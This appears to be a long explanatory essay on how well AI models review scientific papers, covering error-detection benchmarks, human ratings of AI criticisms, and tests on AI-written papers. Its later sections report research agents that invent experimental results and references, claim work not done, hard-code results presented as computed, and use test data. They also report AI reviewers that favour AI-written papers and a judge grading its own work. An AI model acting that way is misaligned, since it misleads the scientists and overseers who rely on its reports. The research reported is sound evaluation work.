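0.29 × 0.34 × 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.41 × 0.43 × 0.44 × 0.48 × 0.58 × 0.64 × 0.70 ≈ 0.00015

Independent reviewers would therefore find practically all 100 errors (99.98%), but the real pool found 93. Three independent reviewers as good as the top three would have found 96, so the other eight systems added much less than their individual scores suggest. This calculation suggests a good deal of overlap between the models, although Litvak describes them as surprisingly uncorrelated.

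Nguyen and colleagues' results show a larger gap. Their six models found 71.6%, 68.1%, 55.8%, 52.6%, 45.4% and 33.0% of the errors when each ran in OpenAIReview. Together they found 83.3%. If their misses had been independent, all six would have found 99.3%, and the best two alone would have found 91%.

The prediction fails because errors are not equally hard. If half of a paper's errors are obvious to every model and no model can find the rest, each reviewer has a recall of 50%. The formula then predicts 75% for two reviewers and 97% for five, but any number of reviewers will find only 50%. Litvak's seven omissions were errors that no system found. They account for the whole shortfall from 100, so the total of 93 can't show whether the systems were otherwise independent.

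Correlation can be added to the calculation. For two reviewers with recalls *r*₁ and *r*₂, the combined recall is:

*r*₁ + *r*₂ − *r*₁*r*₂ − *ρ*√(*r*₁(1 − *r*₁)*r*₂(1 − *r*₂))

Here *ρ* is the correlation between whether one reviewer finds an error and whether the other does. It is zero if they find errors independently. If the reviewers have recalls of 71% and 30%, a correlation of 0.27 reduces their combined recall from 80% to 74%. At a correlation of about 0.42, the weaker reviewer finds nothing that the stronger one missed, so pooling them doesn't improve recall.

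Zubeldia and colleagues found correlations of this size, between 0.2 and 0.54, when they compared six reviewers or groups of reviewers on their astrophysics papers.

A strong reviewer is best paired with one that works differently. The correlation between Skepthical and Claude Code with the longest prompt was 0.27 overall, but only about 0.04 on citations and numbers. Skepthical has to read the cited papers, while Claude Code wrote its own programs to check the calculations. Given their individual recalls of 70.6% and 61.0%, the formula puts their combined recall at about 83%. Repeating one model seems to help much less. Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times and found no additional errors, although varying the models' randomness settings might have changed that.

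Adding reviewers can also be poor value. Litvak's general-purpose models together found 91 errors, and adding the two commercial tools brought the total to 93. Refine.ink added more to the best single model than any other system did, but it costs about 50 dollars per paper, so it makes more sense for a few important papers than for every draft in a loop. The gain depends on the reviewers and papers, so a builder would need to measure it, perhaps by planting errors in the loop's own drafts.

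### False alarms and voting

Pooling also combines the reviewers' mistakes. The eleven systems in Litvak's ranking made 3,641 comments on ten papers, compared with 512 from the best system alone. Pooling found 22 more errors but added 3,129 comments, or about 142 per extra error, before duplicates are merged. Many of those comments may be correct, but someone has to check them.

Even with a single reviewer, false alarms annoy OpenAIReview users. Nguyen and colleagues studied 283 comments that users had voted down and classed 109 as false alarms, the largest category. Only 2.5% of all comments received a vote, so these counts are better evidence of what annoys users than of how often the system is wrong.

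Voting is the obvious way to reduce false alarms. Under a majority vote, three reviewers keep a criticism only if at least two of them make it. Suppose a paper has ten errors, and each reviewer finds six and reports four false alarms. If their catches are independent and no two reviewers report the same false alarm, the average results are:

| Method | Real errors kept | False alarms kept | Precision |
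|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 6.0 | 4 | 60% |
| Pool of three | 9.4 | 12 | 44% |
| Majority vote of three | 6.5 | 0 | 100% |

The pool contains nearly all the real errors but even more false alarms. The vote removes every false alarm but also discards almost three of the real errors in the pool, because only one reviewer found each of them. In practice the vote would be less precise, because reviewers with similar training may report the same false error and outvote one that read the paper correctly.

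Voting works worst on difficult errors. If three independent reviewers each have a recall of 30%, pooling their criticisms finds 66% of the errors, while a majority vote finds only 22%. For independent reviewers of equal ability, a majority vote finds fewer errors than one reviewer alone whenever their recall is below 50%. Every reviewer in Zubeldia and colleagues' study was below that level on citation errors in astrophysics. For such errors, it is better to pool the criticisms and check each one against the paper and its sources, so that a correct criticism can be kept even if only one reviewer made it.

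## Do AI reviewers find the faults that experts find in real papers?

A reviewer that finds 71 of 100 planted errors, like the best one in Litvak's test, may do much worse on the mistakes authors really make. A fairer test uses papers whose authors have admitted an error. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) built such a test, called SPOT, in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*. They searched withdrawal notices for preprints and comments on PubPeer, a website where readers report problems in published papers, and kept only errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. This left 91 errors in 83 papers from ten fields. Of these errors, 32 led to retractions and 59 to published corrections.

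OpenAI's o3, the best of the ten models in 2025, had a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%. No other model's recall exceeded 10.1%. At o3's precision, a reader has to check about 16 alarms to find one confirmed error (1 ÷ 0.061 ≈ 16.4). Over the whole set, the reader would check roughly 315 alarms to find 19 errors, and 72 others would remain undetected. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, finding one error takes more than two and a half hours.

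The real number of false alarms was probably lower. Son and colleagues counted an alarm as false if it did not match one of the 91 confirmed errors, even if it pointed to some other real mistake. They considered such cases highly unlikely, but later evidence suggests they are common. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, ran a checker based on GPT-5 on 2,500 published AI papers, and it reported at least one mistake in 99.2% of them. They examined 316 of the reported mistakes by hand and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. Part of the improvement in precision may come from the checker's use of a second model to recheck each alarm and discard the doubtful ones.

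Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor, such as typos in formulas and wrong cross-references. Bianchi and colleagues judged 86 of them potentially substantive, so a reader would check between three and four alarms for each mistake that might matter. That ratio is optimistic for a typical paper, because they chose papers in which the checker had already reported something substantive.

### Newer models on the same errors

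Detection rates on SPOT vary widely by kind of error. Given four attempts, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated images. GPT-4.1, a much weaker model overall, found 44.4% of the duplicated images.

Newer systems do very well on errors in proofs. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested two approaches on the 26 mathematics and computer science papers in SPOT that contain such errors, 29 in all. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 16 of the errors (55.2%) in a single reading. The Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), using the same model, found 26 (89.7%). PAT divides a paper into segments, gives the harder ones more computing time, and has a separate agent check each segment in depth. In one functional analysis paper, Gemini alone accepted a false claim, while PAT built a counterexample that invalidated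 the main theorem.

The rise from 21.1% to 89.7% overstates the progress. The 21.1% covers every kind of error, including those in images that o3 could not handle, while the 89.7% covers only the kind o3 was already best at. Jayaram and colleagues also used a more lenient grader, which accepted any logically equivalent description of an error. The withdrawal notices are public, so newer models may have been trained on some of them. Still, the single-reading result suggests that one call to a current model would have caught about half of these errors before publication.

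Jayaram and colleagues do not report PAT's precision, so we don't know how many alarms it raises per error. A survey of authors who used an earlier version before submitting to two conferences gives a rough idea. At STOC, a theoretical computer science conference, 55.8% of respondents said the feedback was mostly or entirely grounded in fact, as did 64.8% at ICML, a machine-learning conference. That leaves a good deal of ungrounded feedback, but 11.6% of the STOC respondents and 35.4% of the ICML respondents said PAT had found a significant error in their theory that took more than an hour to fix. Many authors would accept some false alarms to catch such an error.

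### A forty-year-old error and a week-old one

*Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (Toda, 2026) reports a smaller but more closely observed test. Toda, an economist who had helped find or correct errors in four published theory papers, asked several AI systems to check those papers. The cleanest case is Jean Tirole's 1985 paper on asset bubbles, which has more than 2,000 citations. Its error went unreported for about 40 years, and the published correction appeared only in May 2026, the month of Toda's test.

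In part of the proof, Tirole concludes that if the income from an asset becomes negligible over time, the interest rate must settle at the level it would have without the asset. This doesn't follow, because capital could shrink towards zero while the interest rate rises without limit.

Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the review tool Refine all missed this at first. ChatGPT Pro came closest. It said the proof was not fully rigorous, but it pointed to a different gap and called the core logic correct. Toda then steered each system towards the faulty step. Gemini defended the proof until Toda uploaded the published correction. Claude conceded the gap but could not construct a valid counterexample. ChatGPT Pro conceded it after one follow-up question, and after several more it produced a counterexample different from the one Toda had published, with a complete proof.

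Toda concludes that no model located a true error without substantial human guidance. That describes the Tirole test well but understates ChatGPT Pro's results on the other papers. From the first prompt, ChatGPT Pro found the flaw in a 1992 proof by Narayana Kocherlakota and supplied a repair that Toda thought more elegant than the published one. It also immediately found gaps in the proof from one of Toda's own papers. However, Toda's prompts named the result to check, which is a large hint, and corrections to these papers had been public for years, so the model may have learned about the errors in training.

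By contrast, Gemini found a bug in a cryptography preprint by Ziyi Guan and Eylon Yogev when researchers used it as an adversarial reviewer. The preprint claimed to build a SNARG, a very short proof that a computer can check quickly, for a huge class of problems, using only a well-studied assumption called learning with errors. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini* (2026), a collection of Google case studies, calls this goal the field's "holy grail". According to zkSecurity's *When LLM Review Cryptography Papers*, Guan announced the bug a few days after the preprint had been celebrated online. Guan and Yogev did not know how to fix it and withdrew the main claim.

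The instructions may explain some of the difference. Toda began by asking whether a proof was correct, and the models mostly answered yes. The cryptography prompt made Gemini review the paper, criticise its own review and then repeat both steps. Toda's test is therefore better evidence about simply asking a chatbot for its opinion than about adversarial review.

But one success can't show how often the method works, especially one from a collection of successes. zkSecurity notes that Gemini also raised less relevant issues, and Google does not say whether Gemini raised any false alarms. People had had only days to find this bug, compared with four decades for Tirole's.

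### What 45 scientists thought of the criticisms

Referees mostly ask for missing controls, question interpretations and point out conclusions that go too far, rather than identify errors that lead to retractions. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) compared people and AI on this broader job in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*. They asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, which took a total of 469 hours. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct and significant, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it.

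The journals' referees wrote the human criticisms. The AI reviewers could read the code and supplementary files and search the web, except the publishers' sites. The last column below gives the share of criticisms that met all three standards.

| Reviewer | Correct | Enough evidence | Met all three standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human on each paper | 92.3% | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 97.1% | 60.0% |
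| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Lowest-rated human on each paper | 79.1% | 89.7% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2 was wrong more often than the top-rated human referee, but its correct criticisms were more often important. Only GPT-5.2 had a statistically significant lead over that referee, though all three models clearly beat the lowest-rated one on the combined measure.

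These percentages measure precision, which favours short reviews. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, so they had reason to choose their best. The human referees had no limit and made nearly nine on average, including small points that lowered their percentage. The top-rated humans received 544 ratings that met all three standards, while GPT-5.2 received 259, so an author who wanted as many good criticisms as possible would still have done better with the top-rated human. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they judged that GPT-5.2 matched or exceeded the top-rated human in 48.6% of cases, which is impressive but a weaker result than 60.0% against 48.2% suggests.

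### How much the reviewers overlap

Kim and colleagues also compared pairs of criticisms from different reviewers. In 21% of the pairs from two AI reviewers, both criticisms were about the same problem in the same part of the paper, compared with 3% of the pairs from two humans.

Counting pairs exaggerates the contrast, because longer reviews produce many more pairs. Two AI reviews with four criticisms each form 16 pairs, of which about three (21%) match. Two human reviews with nine criticisms each form 81 pairs, of which two or three (3%) match. So two AI reviewers share perhaps three-quarters of their criticisms, while two humans share about a quarter. The gap is still large, so a second AI reviewer adds much less than a second human.

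In Kim and colleagues' study, a single AI reviewer raised 26.9% of a human referee's criticisms, about as many as another human did. Liang, Zhang and colleagues had found a similar result with GPT-4, whose overlap with human referees of Nature-journal papers was 30.85%, compared with 28.58% between two humans. Three AI reviewers in Kim and colleagues' study together raised 46.3%, less than the roughly 61% (1 − 0.731³) expected if they had worked independently.

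The three AI reviewers commented on 83.0% of the parts of the paper that the humans commented on, but they often raised different objections. About a quarter of the AI criticisms were ones no human had made, and the scientists rated 81.8% of these as correct.

### Recurring weaknesses

The scientists left 260 comments about the AI reviewers' weaknesses, which Kim and colleagues sorted into 16 types. The five most common account for 189 of them:

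- The reviewer did not know the norms of the field (54 comments). GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing everything needed to reproduce its analysis, but experiments at CERN normally keep that material internal.
- It made excessive demands or asked for work outside the paper's scope (46).
- It said something was missing when the paper contained it (37). Claude accused an air-pollution study of ignoring a known bias in climate models, although the paper described a correction for that bias and gave the equation.
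- The three AI reviewers repeated one another (28).
- The review was vague or wordy and did not say what to change (24).

AI reviewers seem to be unreliable in both directions about what a paper leaves out. Some agents falsely reported missing material, while the systems in Litvak's test overlooked material that was actually missing. Kim and colleagues suggest that the agents lose track of details when they have to read many long files.

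The AI reviewers were strongest at work that people find tedious. The scientists most often praised their checks of statistics and methods (45 comments), followed by their reading of the code (28). In a paper on using neural networks to model solids, GPT-5.2 compared an equation with the algorithm and the code and found that a reader could not tell which version the authors had used. The scientist who rated this criticism was impressed and admitted to not regularly checking code because it takes too long.

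Kim and colleagues also used the scientists' ratings to build a benchmark for newer models, with an AI judge in place of the scientists. It measures recall, the share of the best human criticisms that an AI reviewer raises, as well as precision. With a limit of five criticisms, GPT-5.4 had a precision of 93.8% but a recall of only 26.6%. Raising the limit to fifteen increased its recall to 42.3% without lowering its precision. The model could therefore find more than the lower limit let it report, but it still missed more than half of the criticisms that experts valued most.

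### King and Worthington's comparison

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) makes the strongest claim for AI reviewers. The study used 124 papers that researchers had submitted to rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays experts to review drafts before journal submission. These expert reviews set a high standard for the AI, since 88% of the 74 authors who answered a survey rated the review they received as high or very high in quality.

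In King and Worthington's study, Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, first with the human reviewers' guidelines and no tools, then with a specially written prompt and web search. GPT-5.5 compared the AI and human reviews on the topics relevant to each paper and ranked the AI review higher in 87 to 100% of pairs, depending on the area. King and Worthington also report that the AI reviews contained no invented sources and had about a third of the human reviews' rate of incorrect claims. Former journal editors judged a sample without knowing which reviews came from AI, and they also preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases, according to *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026).

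Critics responded within days. Heng Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that AI models think alike, so one model's preference for another's review is weak evidence. King and Worthington anticipated part of this problem by choosing a judge from a different model family and testing whether it still preferred the AI reviews after they rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. This addresses a bias towards AI prose, but not a shared idea of what a good review should discuss. For example, two models could both treat requests for more robustness checks as a sign of a thorough review.

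Heng Li's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that the editors had not read the papers as closely as an author or a referee would. An editor can see that a review is clear, specific and polite without studying the paper, but can't easily tell whether its main criticism is right. The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study were better placed to judge, and they found the best human referees more accurate than any of the AI reviewers. The two studies used different models, and Claude Opus 4.8 may be better than its predecessor, but the difference in judges is at least as likely to explain the different results.

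Other replies disagree about how far the result extends. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, calls the methodology flawed. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, accepts the result as limited evidence that AI can help improve papers, but argues that publication decisions still need an accountable editor. Turner's narrower reading fits the experiment better than its title does. RapidPeer asks its reviewers for constructive suggestions throughout the paper and tells them not to focus on whether it suits a particular journal, so the experiment mostly compares advice on improving papers.

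### What authors and committees said

Heng Li argues that the people who matter are the authors and referees, and that they generally prefer human reviews. One study Li cites supports this: authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. The largest survey, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026), does not support it. The survey collected 5,834 responses about the reviews at AAAI-26, 2,009 of them about the AI reviews. Respondents rated the AI reviews higher than the human reviews on six of nine criteria. The largest advantage, 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2, was for identifying technical errors.

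Respondents rated the AI reviews worse on the other three measures: dwelling too much on minor issues (by 0.38 points), making technical errors (0.22) and giving unhelpful suggestions (0.11). The most frequent complaint in written comments was poor judgment of a paper's novelty and importance.

Committee members, who could compare the AI review with other reviews of the same paper, had more mixed opinions. 46.6% agreed that the AI review found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it missed points a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said the AI review changed their view of the paper.

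The survey covered real submissions, but it was voluntary and everyone knew which reviews came from AI. Because the AI reviews gave no scores, authors whose papers had just been rejected had more reason to resent the human reviewers than the AI, and authors did favour the AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. Authors also did not have to answer the AI's criticisms one by one, as Heng Li points out, so a long list of small points was much easier to like.

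### Reviews of student projects

*Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (Lee, Szegda and colleagues, 2026) compares the faults that AI and human reviewers found in 72 projects from a graduate statistics course. The students modelled processes that can't be observed directly, such as the spread of a disease inferred from reported cases. About five students reviewed each project, and the instructor checked their points and added more. Four agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 with different instructions then reviewed the same projects, with access to the code.

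On average, each agent raised between 32 and 36% of the human points. All four missed 271 points, mostly about these matters:

| What the missed points concerned | Number |
|---|---|
| Argument and narrative | 79 |
| Interpretation of results | 77 |
| Figures, tables and presentation | 60 |
| How to improve the model | 40 |
| Knowledge of the subject or data | 15 |

People noticed faults such as a group rejecting a hypothesis and then drawing a positive conclusion from the same statistical test. The agents found plausible faults that people had missed, especially code that ran without an error but calculated the wrong thing. In one case, a variable counted recoveries from a disease, but the rest of the model treated it as new infections. In another, a group had evaluated its model on simulated data instead of the real data.

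More detailed instructions changed what the agents found but didn't clearly increase their agreement with people. An agent with a checklist and course notes criticised about 13 of the 16 projects from one semester for not comparing their model with a simpler one. The agent without them never raised this as a major fault, but it found more errors in the code. A checklist seems to redirect a reviewer's attention as much as broaden it, which is a reason to give several reviewers different checklists.

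Despite the low agreement with people, an agent's other points may have been correct. The agent without instructions raised six or seven major points per project that no person had raised, and Lee and colleagues did not verify all of them. The human points also came from several students and an instructor, so matching them is a demanding standard for one reviewer.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between fields. A proof's reasoning is on the page, so a reviewer can test each step without knowing much about how the discipline works. But a reviewer of an experiment needs to know which controls are standard, which data people normally share and which objections would be unreasonable. This matches the evidence. PAT found 26 of 29 proof errors, while the scientists in Kim and colleagues' study complained most about ignorance of field norms.

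But field can't explain all of the disagreement, because two earlier comparisons on medical journal articles, both cited by King and Worthington, reached opposite conclusions. In one, on 119 articles from *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. In the other, two editors at a cardiology journal, who didn't know which reviews were AI-written, rated the AI reviews of 40 manuscripts higher than the human ones on five of seven criteria.

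The results also depend on who judges the criticisms, and even experts disagree. When two scientists in Kim and colleagues' study rated the same criticism, they agreed 85.8% of the time on whether it was correct but only 59.9% of the time on how significant it was. GPT-5.2's lead over the best humans depends on the judgments of significance, because it scored lower than they did on correctness.

The most important difference between these tests is whether they measure finding errors or giving advice. A review that offers nine sensible suggestions but misses the mistake that invalidates the main theorem would probably beat most human reviews in King and Worthington's comparison and score zero on SPOT. A review that finds the mistake but also raises fifteen false alarms would probably lose to most human reviews in that comparison but get credit on SPOT. Adversarial review is meant to find faults,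 so tests with confirmed errors are more relevant to it, but the good recent results cover only proofs and equations. For other kinds of fault, the best evidence is the share of expert criticisms that an AI reviewer also raises, which is usually between a quarter and a half.

King and Worthington say they did not measure how much revisions improved the papers, and Heng Li found no study that tested AI reviews in a realistic cycle of review and response.

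## How well do AI reviewers judge papers that AI wrote?

Most of the tests so far used papers written by people, but in a review loop the reviewer reads papers written by an AI agent. Clumsy prose in a human draft can signal careless work, but a language model writes fluently whether or not the research is sound. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis of 18,787 ICLR submissions in which the link between acceptance and later citations weakened. One explanation its author offers is that good presentation has become a poorer guide to quality because polishing a paper now takes little effort.

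Many faults in AI-written papers are also mismatches between the text and the code or data, which a reviewer who reads only the manuscript can't see. And the author and reviewer may be the same model, or models with similar training, and so share preferences.

A paper by The AI Scientist about a way of generating data describes a rise in error from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement", which a careful reader can catch from the text alone. Finding two other faults takes information from outside the paper. It names the wrong graphics processors, and a layer meant to enlarge the model's input did not do so because the code used only two of its dimensions. Yamada and colleagues, who built the system, knew which processors it had used and could read the code. They write that their automated reviewer raised valid concerns but only partly identified the paper's real shortcomings.

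### Do AI reviewers favour AI-written text?

Language models seem to favour text written by language models. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) cites one experiment in which models rated their own text higher and another in which AI assistants consistently preferred options presented by an AI.

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same preference in reviews of whole papers. An agent running DeepSeek models used the keywords from 100 human-written ICLR submissions to write papers on the same topics. AI reviewers scored the AI-written papers significantly higher than the matching human ones, a preference that human reviewers did not share.

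None of the experimental results in the AI-written papers were real. Running the experiments would have cost too much, so the agent predicted the results instead. To keep the comparison fair, Li and colleagues capped each predicted improvement at the improvement in the matching human paper. The AI reviewers therefore preferred papers with invented numbers to papers that mostly reported real work.

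The main reviewer, GPT-5.5, judged human papers reasonably well, matching the conference's decision 80% of the time on 100 ICLR submissions, half of which had been accepted. A builder who tested it only on human papers would have had no warning of how it would treat AI-written ones.

Using a reviewer from another company would not have helped either, since GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and a newer DeepSeek model all showed the same pattern when reviewing papers written by DeepSeek models. Yang and colleagues advise choosing a reviewer from a different model family, which may still help with blind spots but doesn't seem to remove this bias.

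AI reviewers are lenient toward AI-written papers partly because they are lenient toward papers in general. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), models rate papers systematically higher than human reviewers do. Phrases such as "highly recommend" or "significant contribution" appeared in 47 of 50 reviews by Llama, Meta's open model, and in 44 of 192 human reviews. But equal leniency toward all papers would raise the scores of human-written papers as well as AI-written ones.

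*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* also cites evidence that AI reviewers inflate the ratings of especially weak papers. If AI-written papers are weaker on average, this inflation would narrow the gap between their scores and those of human-written papers, but it shouldn't reverse it. Li and colleagues found that the AI-written papers scored higher, so something about AI-written text probably raises its scores. They also found higher scores for papers that a language model had polished. Wang and colleagues report that authors who set out to deceive AI reviewers can also get better reviews without better evidence.

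### Agents4Science

The Agents4Science conference tested AI reviewers on AI-written papers in public. Its organisers describe the results in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025). The selection had four steps:

1. The conference received 315 submissions and rejected 62 because they were incomplete.
2. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each reviewed the remaining 253 and scored them from 1 to 6.
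3. The 79 papers with an average score of at least 4.0 went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews.
4. The organisers considered both sets of reviews and accepted 48 papers.

All three models had the same instructions, which the organisers had refined on human-written ICLR papers to bring the AI scores into line with human ones. On the AI-written papers, the models differed greatly in severity:

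| Reviewer | Average score (253 papers) | Average distance from the human score (79 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

Two scores on this scale can differ by at most five points, so Gemini's average distance of 2.73 is very large. In one review, Gemini called a paper "technically flawless, rigorously evaluated, and highly impactful", but the human expert suspected that the authors had either not finished the experiments or reported only the favourable ones.

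Averaging gives a lenient reviewer a lot of influence. A paper with scores of 6, 3 and 3 reaches the pass mark of 4.0 even though two of its three reviewers scored it below that. The organisers could have corrected for severity by comparing each score with that reviewer's own average, but this would not have fixed the differences in how the models ranked the papers. The average correlation between two models' scores was only 0.48.

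The AI reviewers did find real errors. All three noticed that one paper's abstract didn't match its content, and a reviewer of another paper noticed that a statistic was 0.0148 in the text but 0.005 in a table. A reviewer can find both errors by comparing one part of a paper with another. Finding invented references requires looking outside the paper, so the organisers used a separate program that searched the web for every reference. It flagged at least one reference as possibly invented in 142 of the 253 papers.

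A paper could pass the AI reviewers and still not be worth reading. Risa Wechsler, an astrophysicist who reviewed for the conference, said in *A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science* (Science News, 2025) that the papers she saw were technically correct but "neither interesting nor important". She added that AI's technical skill can hide poor scientific judgment.

The conference provides less evidence about the AI reviewers' rejections. Human experts read only the 79 highest-scoring papers, so nobody knows how many of the other 174 deserved to be read too. Humans also did some of the work on the papers. Authors reported that AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage for only 23.3% of submissions and 14.9% of accepted papers. Agents working alone would probably have produced worse papers.

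### When most of the papers are poor

The AI Scientist's automated reviewer is also lenient. It accepted 52% of the papers that a conference had rejected, compared with 17% for human committees. It rejected only 17% of the papers that the conference had accepted, compared with 52% for the committees. The reviewer and the committees had the same overall accuracy, but their errors matter differently if most of the papers are bad.

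Wang and colleagues describe FARS, an automated system that produced 166 machine learning papers. In 282 reviews of 140 of them, the average score was 3.17, and only 11.4% of the papers reached an average of 6, a common threshold for acceptance.

Suppose 11 of every 100 AI-written papers deserve acceptance, and error rates are the same as on human-written papers. The automated reviewer would accept about 9 of the good papers and 46 of the 89 poor ones, so only one in six acceptances would be correct. A human committee would accept about 5 good papers and 15 poor ones, so one in four would be correct. If the automated reviewer also favours AI-written text, its results would be worse.

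Making the reviewer stricter helps with such a pool, but not by making it better at telling good papers from bad. In a test of different prompts, Yamada and colleagues told the reviewer to reject papers if uncertain. It then accepted 18% of the papers that had been rejected, down from 45%, but it also rejected 41% of those that had been accepted, up from 15%. Its balanced accuracy hardly changed. In the example above, the stricter reviewer would accept six or seven good papers and 16 poor ones.

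In adversarial review, a prompt that asks the reviewer to be harsh could have the same effect. Builders should therefore check whether a harsher reviewer tells good papers from bad ones more accurately or just rejects more of them. Harsh verdicts on AI-written papers are easy to get right, as with the two clear rejections in Kirgis and colleagues' study.

### Three papers at a workshop

Yamada and colleagues also submitted three of The AI Scientist's papers to human reviewers at an ICLR 2025 workshop, with the organisers' permission. People had selected these three from 37 write-ups and had not edited them. The workshop welcomed negative results and accepted about 70% of submissions. Its reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers were AI-generated, but not which ones.

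One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, though the team withdrew it as planned. The other two scored too low. The automated reviewer rated all three below the acceptance threshold under its usual prompt, which is written for the standards of a leading conference. After the team adjusted the prompt for a workshop, the reviewer rated only the successful paper above the threshold.

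The reviewer therefore agreed with people on all three papers. The team's own researchers also thought one paper was good enough for a workshop and none was good enough for the main conference. But three papers are too few to show much, and the result depended on choosing the right prompt.

The successful paper tested whether a penalty during training would help a neural network handle new arithmetic problems, and found that it did not. When the team read the paper's code, they discovered that about 57% of the test problems also appeared in the training data, because the program had generated both sets at random without checking for duplicates.

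The overlap weakens the paper's main finding. A network can solve a repeated problem from memory, so a test full of repeats could hide a real difference in how well two networks handle new problems. The workshop reviewers sensibly asked for a better explanation of the penalty and for tests on other tasks and kinds of network. They didn't mention the overlap, which they had no way to see in the paper.

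The paper describes the penalty so unclearly that a reader could think it applied to the network's internal memory, when the code applied it to the network's input. The wording misled at least one human reviewer, whose summary makes this mistake and who gave the paper its highest score. Human reviewers are therefore an imperfect standard for judging AI reviewers here, since they too can reward a plausible description of something that didn't happen.

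### Ten accepted papers

*MLReplicate* (Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human reviews of papers from six automated research systems. Each system attempted the same eight research tasks, each based on a different award-winning paper from ICML 2025. Of the 48 attempts, three produced no paper and eight produced papers under the three-page minimum. Three AI reviewers built for a conference on AI scientists assessed the other 37 and accepted ten.

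Three people then reviewed each of the ten papers, knowing that AI had written them. Their average rating for each system fell between borderline reject and reject.

The study's best-known figure, 59%, is the share of all human evaluations in which the reviewer reported fabricated or unsupported claims, according to the results section. The abstract wrongly gives it as the share of "accepted automated reviews" that contained such claims. That sounds like a share of the accepted papers, but 59% of ten papers would be 5.9 papers. With three evaluations of each paper, there were about 30, and the reviewer reported such claims in roughly 18 of them. Those 18 must concern at least six of the ten papers and could concern all of them.

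Some of these faults were visible in the text of the papers. The AI reviewers accepted one paper from the AI Researcher system, but all three human reviewers gave it a strong reject. Its faults included template placeholders where the names of the dataset and the measures should have been. Human reviewers also found duplicate tables and contradictory claims about speed in papers from another system, CycleResearcher. An AI reviewer can notice such faults without seeing the code, so limited access can't be the only reason for its leniency.

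The human reviewers missed other faults too. CycleResearcher writes papers without running experiments, so any new experimental results in them are invented. Only 33% of the human evaluations of its papers reported fabrication, the lowest rate of the four systems with accepted papers. Gaddipati and colleagues note that its text was more fluent than that of the other systems, which may have made its fabricated results more convincing.

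Across the ten papers, AI and human scores correlated at 0.77 for soundness and 0.84 for significance, but only 0.29 for the overall rating. The AI reviewers may have recognised which papers were sounder but set too low a standard. This is tentative because there were only ten papers, all of which the AI reviewers had already accepted. The systems ran mostly on models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o, so their cruder faults may now be rare.

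### Faults outside the text

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer agents. Ten scientists, most connected with US national laboratories, helped set 15 open research problems that followed from published or forthcoming papers. For each problem, they listed the conditions a successful follow-up would have to meet. Nine agents attempted every problem and submitted a paper with its code and logs of what the code did.

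None of the 135 submissions met all the conditions, and 114 failed a check of their integrity. The judge was GPT-6 Astra, which assessed each submission four times and could read the code and logs as well as the paper. It found these faults, and many submissions had more than one:

| Fault | Submissions (of 135) | Could a reader of the text alone see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Paper does not match its code | 90 | No |
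| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 | Only if the paper also contradicts itself |
| Paper claims work that was not done | 68 | Rarely, for example if the promised results are missing |
| Agent used test data during development | 23 | Only if the paper describes it |
| Misleading comparison or conclusion | 21 | Often |
| Misreported results for an existing method | 15 | Only by looking up the original results |
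| Results written into the code but presented as computed | 2 | No |

The last column is a judgment based on the nature of each fault, since Lee and colleagues did not test a reviewer that saw only the text. If it is roughly right, the three most common faults are mostly invisible in the manuscript. A careful reviewer could find no contradiction in the text and approve a paper whose main experiment never took place. The easiest fault to see in the text, a misleading comparison or conclusion, affected fewer than one submission in six.

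The newest agents did much better. Only three of the nine passed the integrity check on any problem. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The judge found that 12 of Claude Opus 5's submissions didn't match their code and 14 had numbers that contradicted the evidence. It found neither fault in GPT-6 Astra's papers.

However, GPT-6 Astra was grading its own work, so its lead could partly reflect a preference for its own kind of paper. Checking whether a number matches a log depends less on taste than giving an overall score does, and the judge also recorded a large improvement from Claude Opus 5 to Opus 5.5. But Lee and colleagues did not include any papers by GPT-6 Astra when they compared the judge's verdicts with those of experts.

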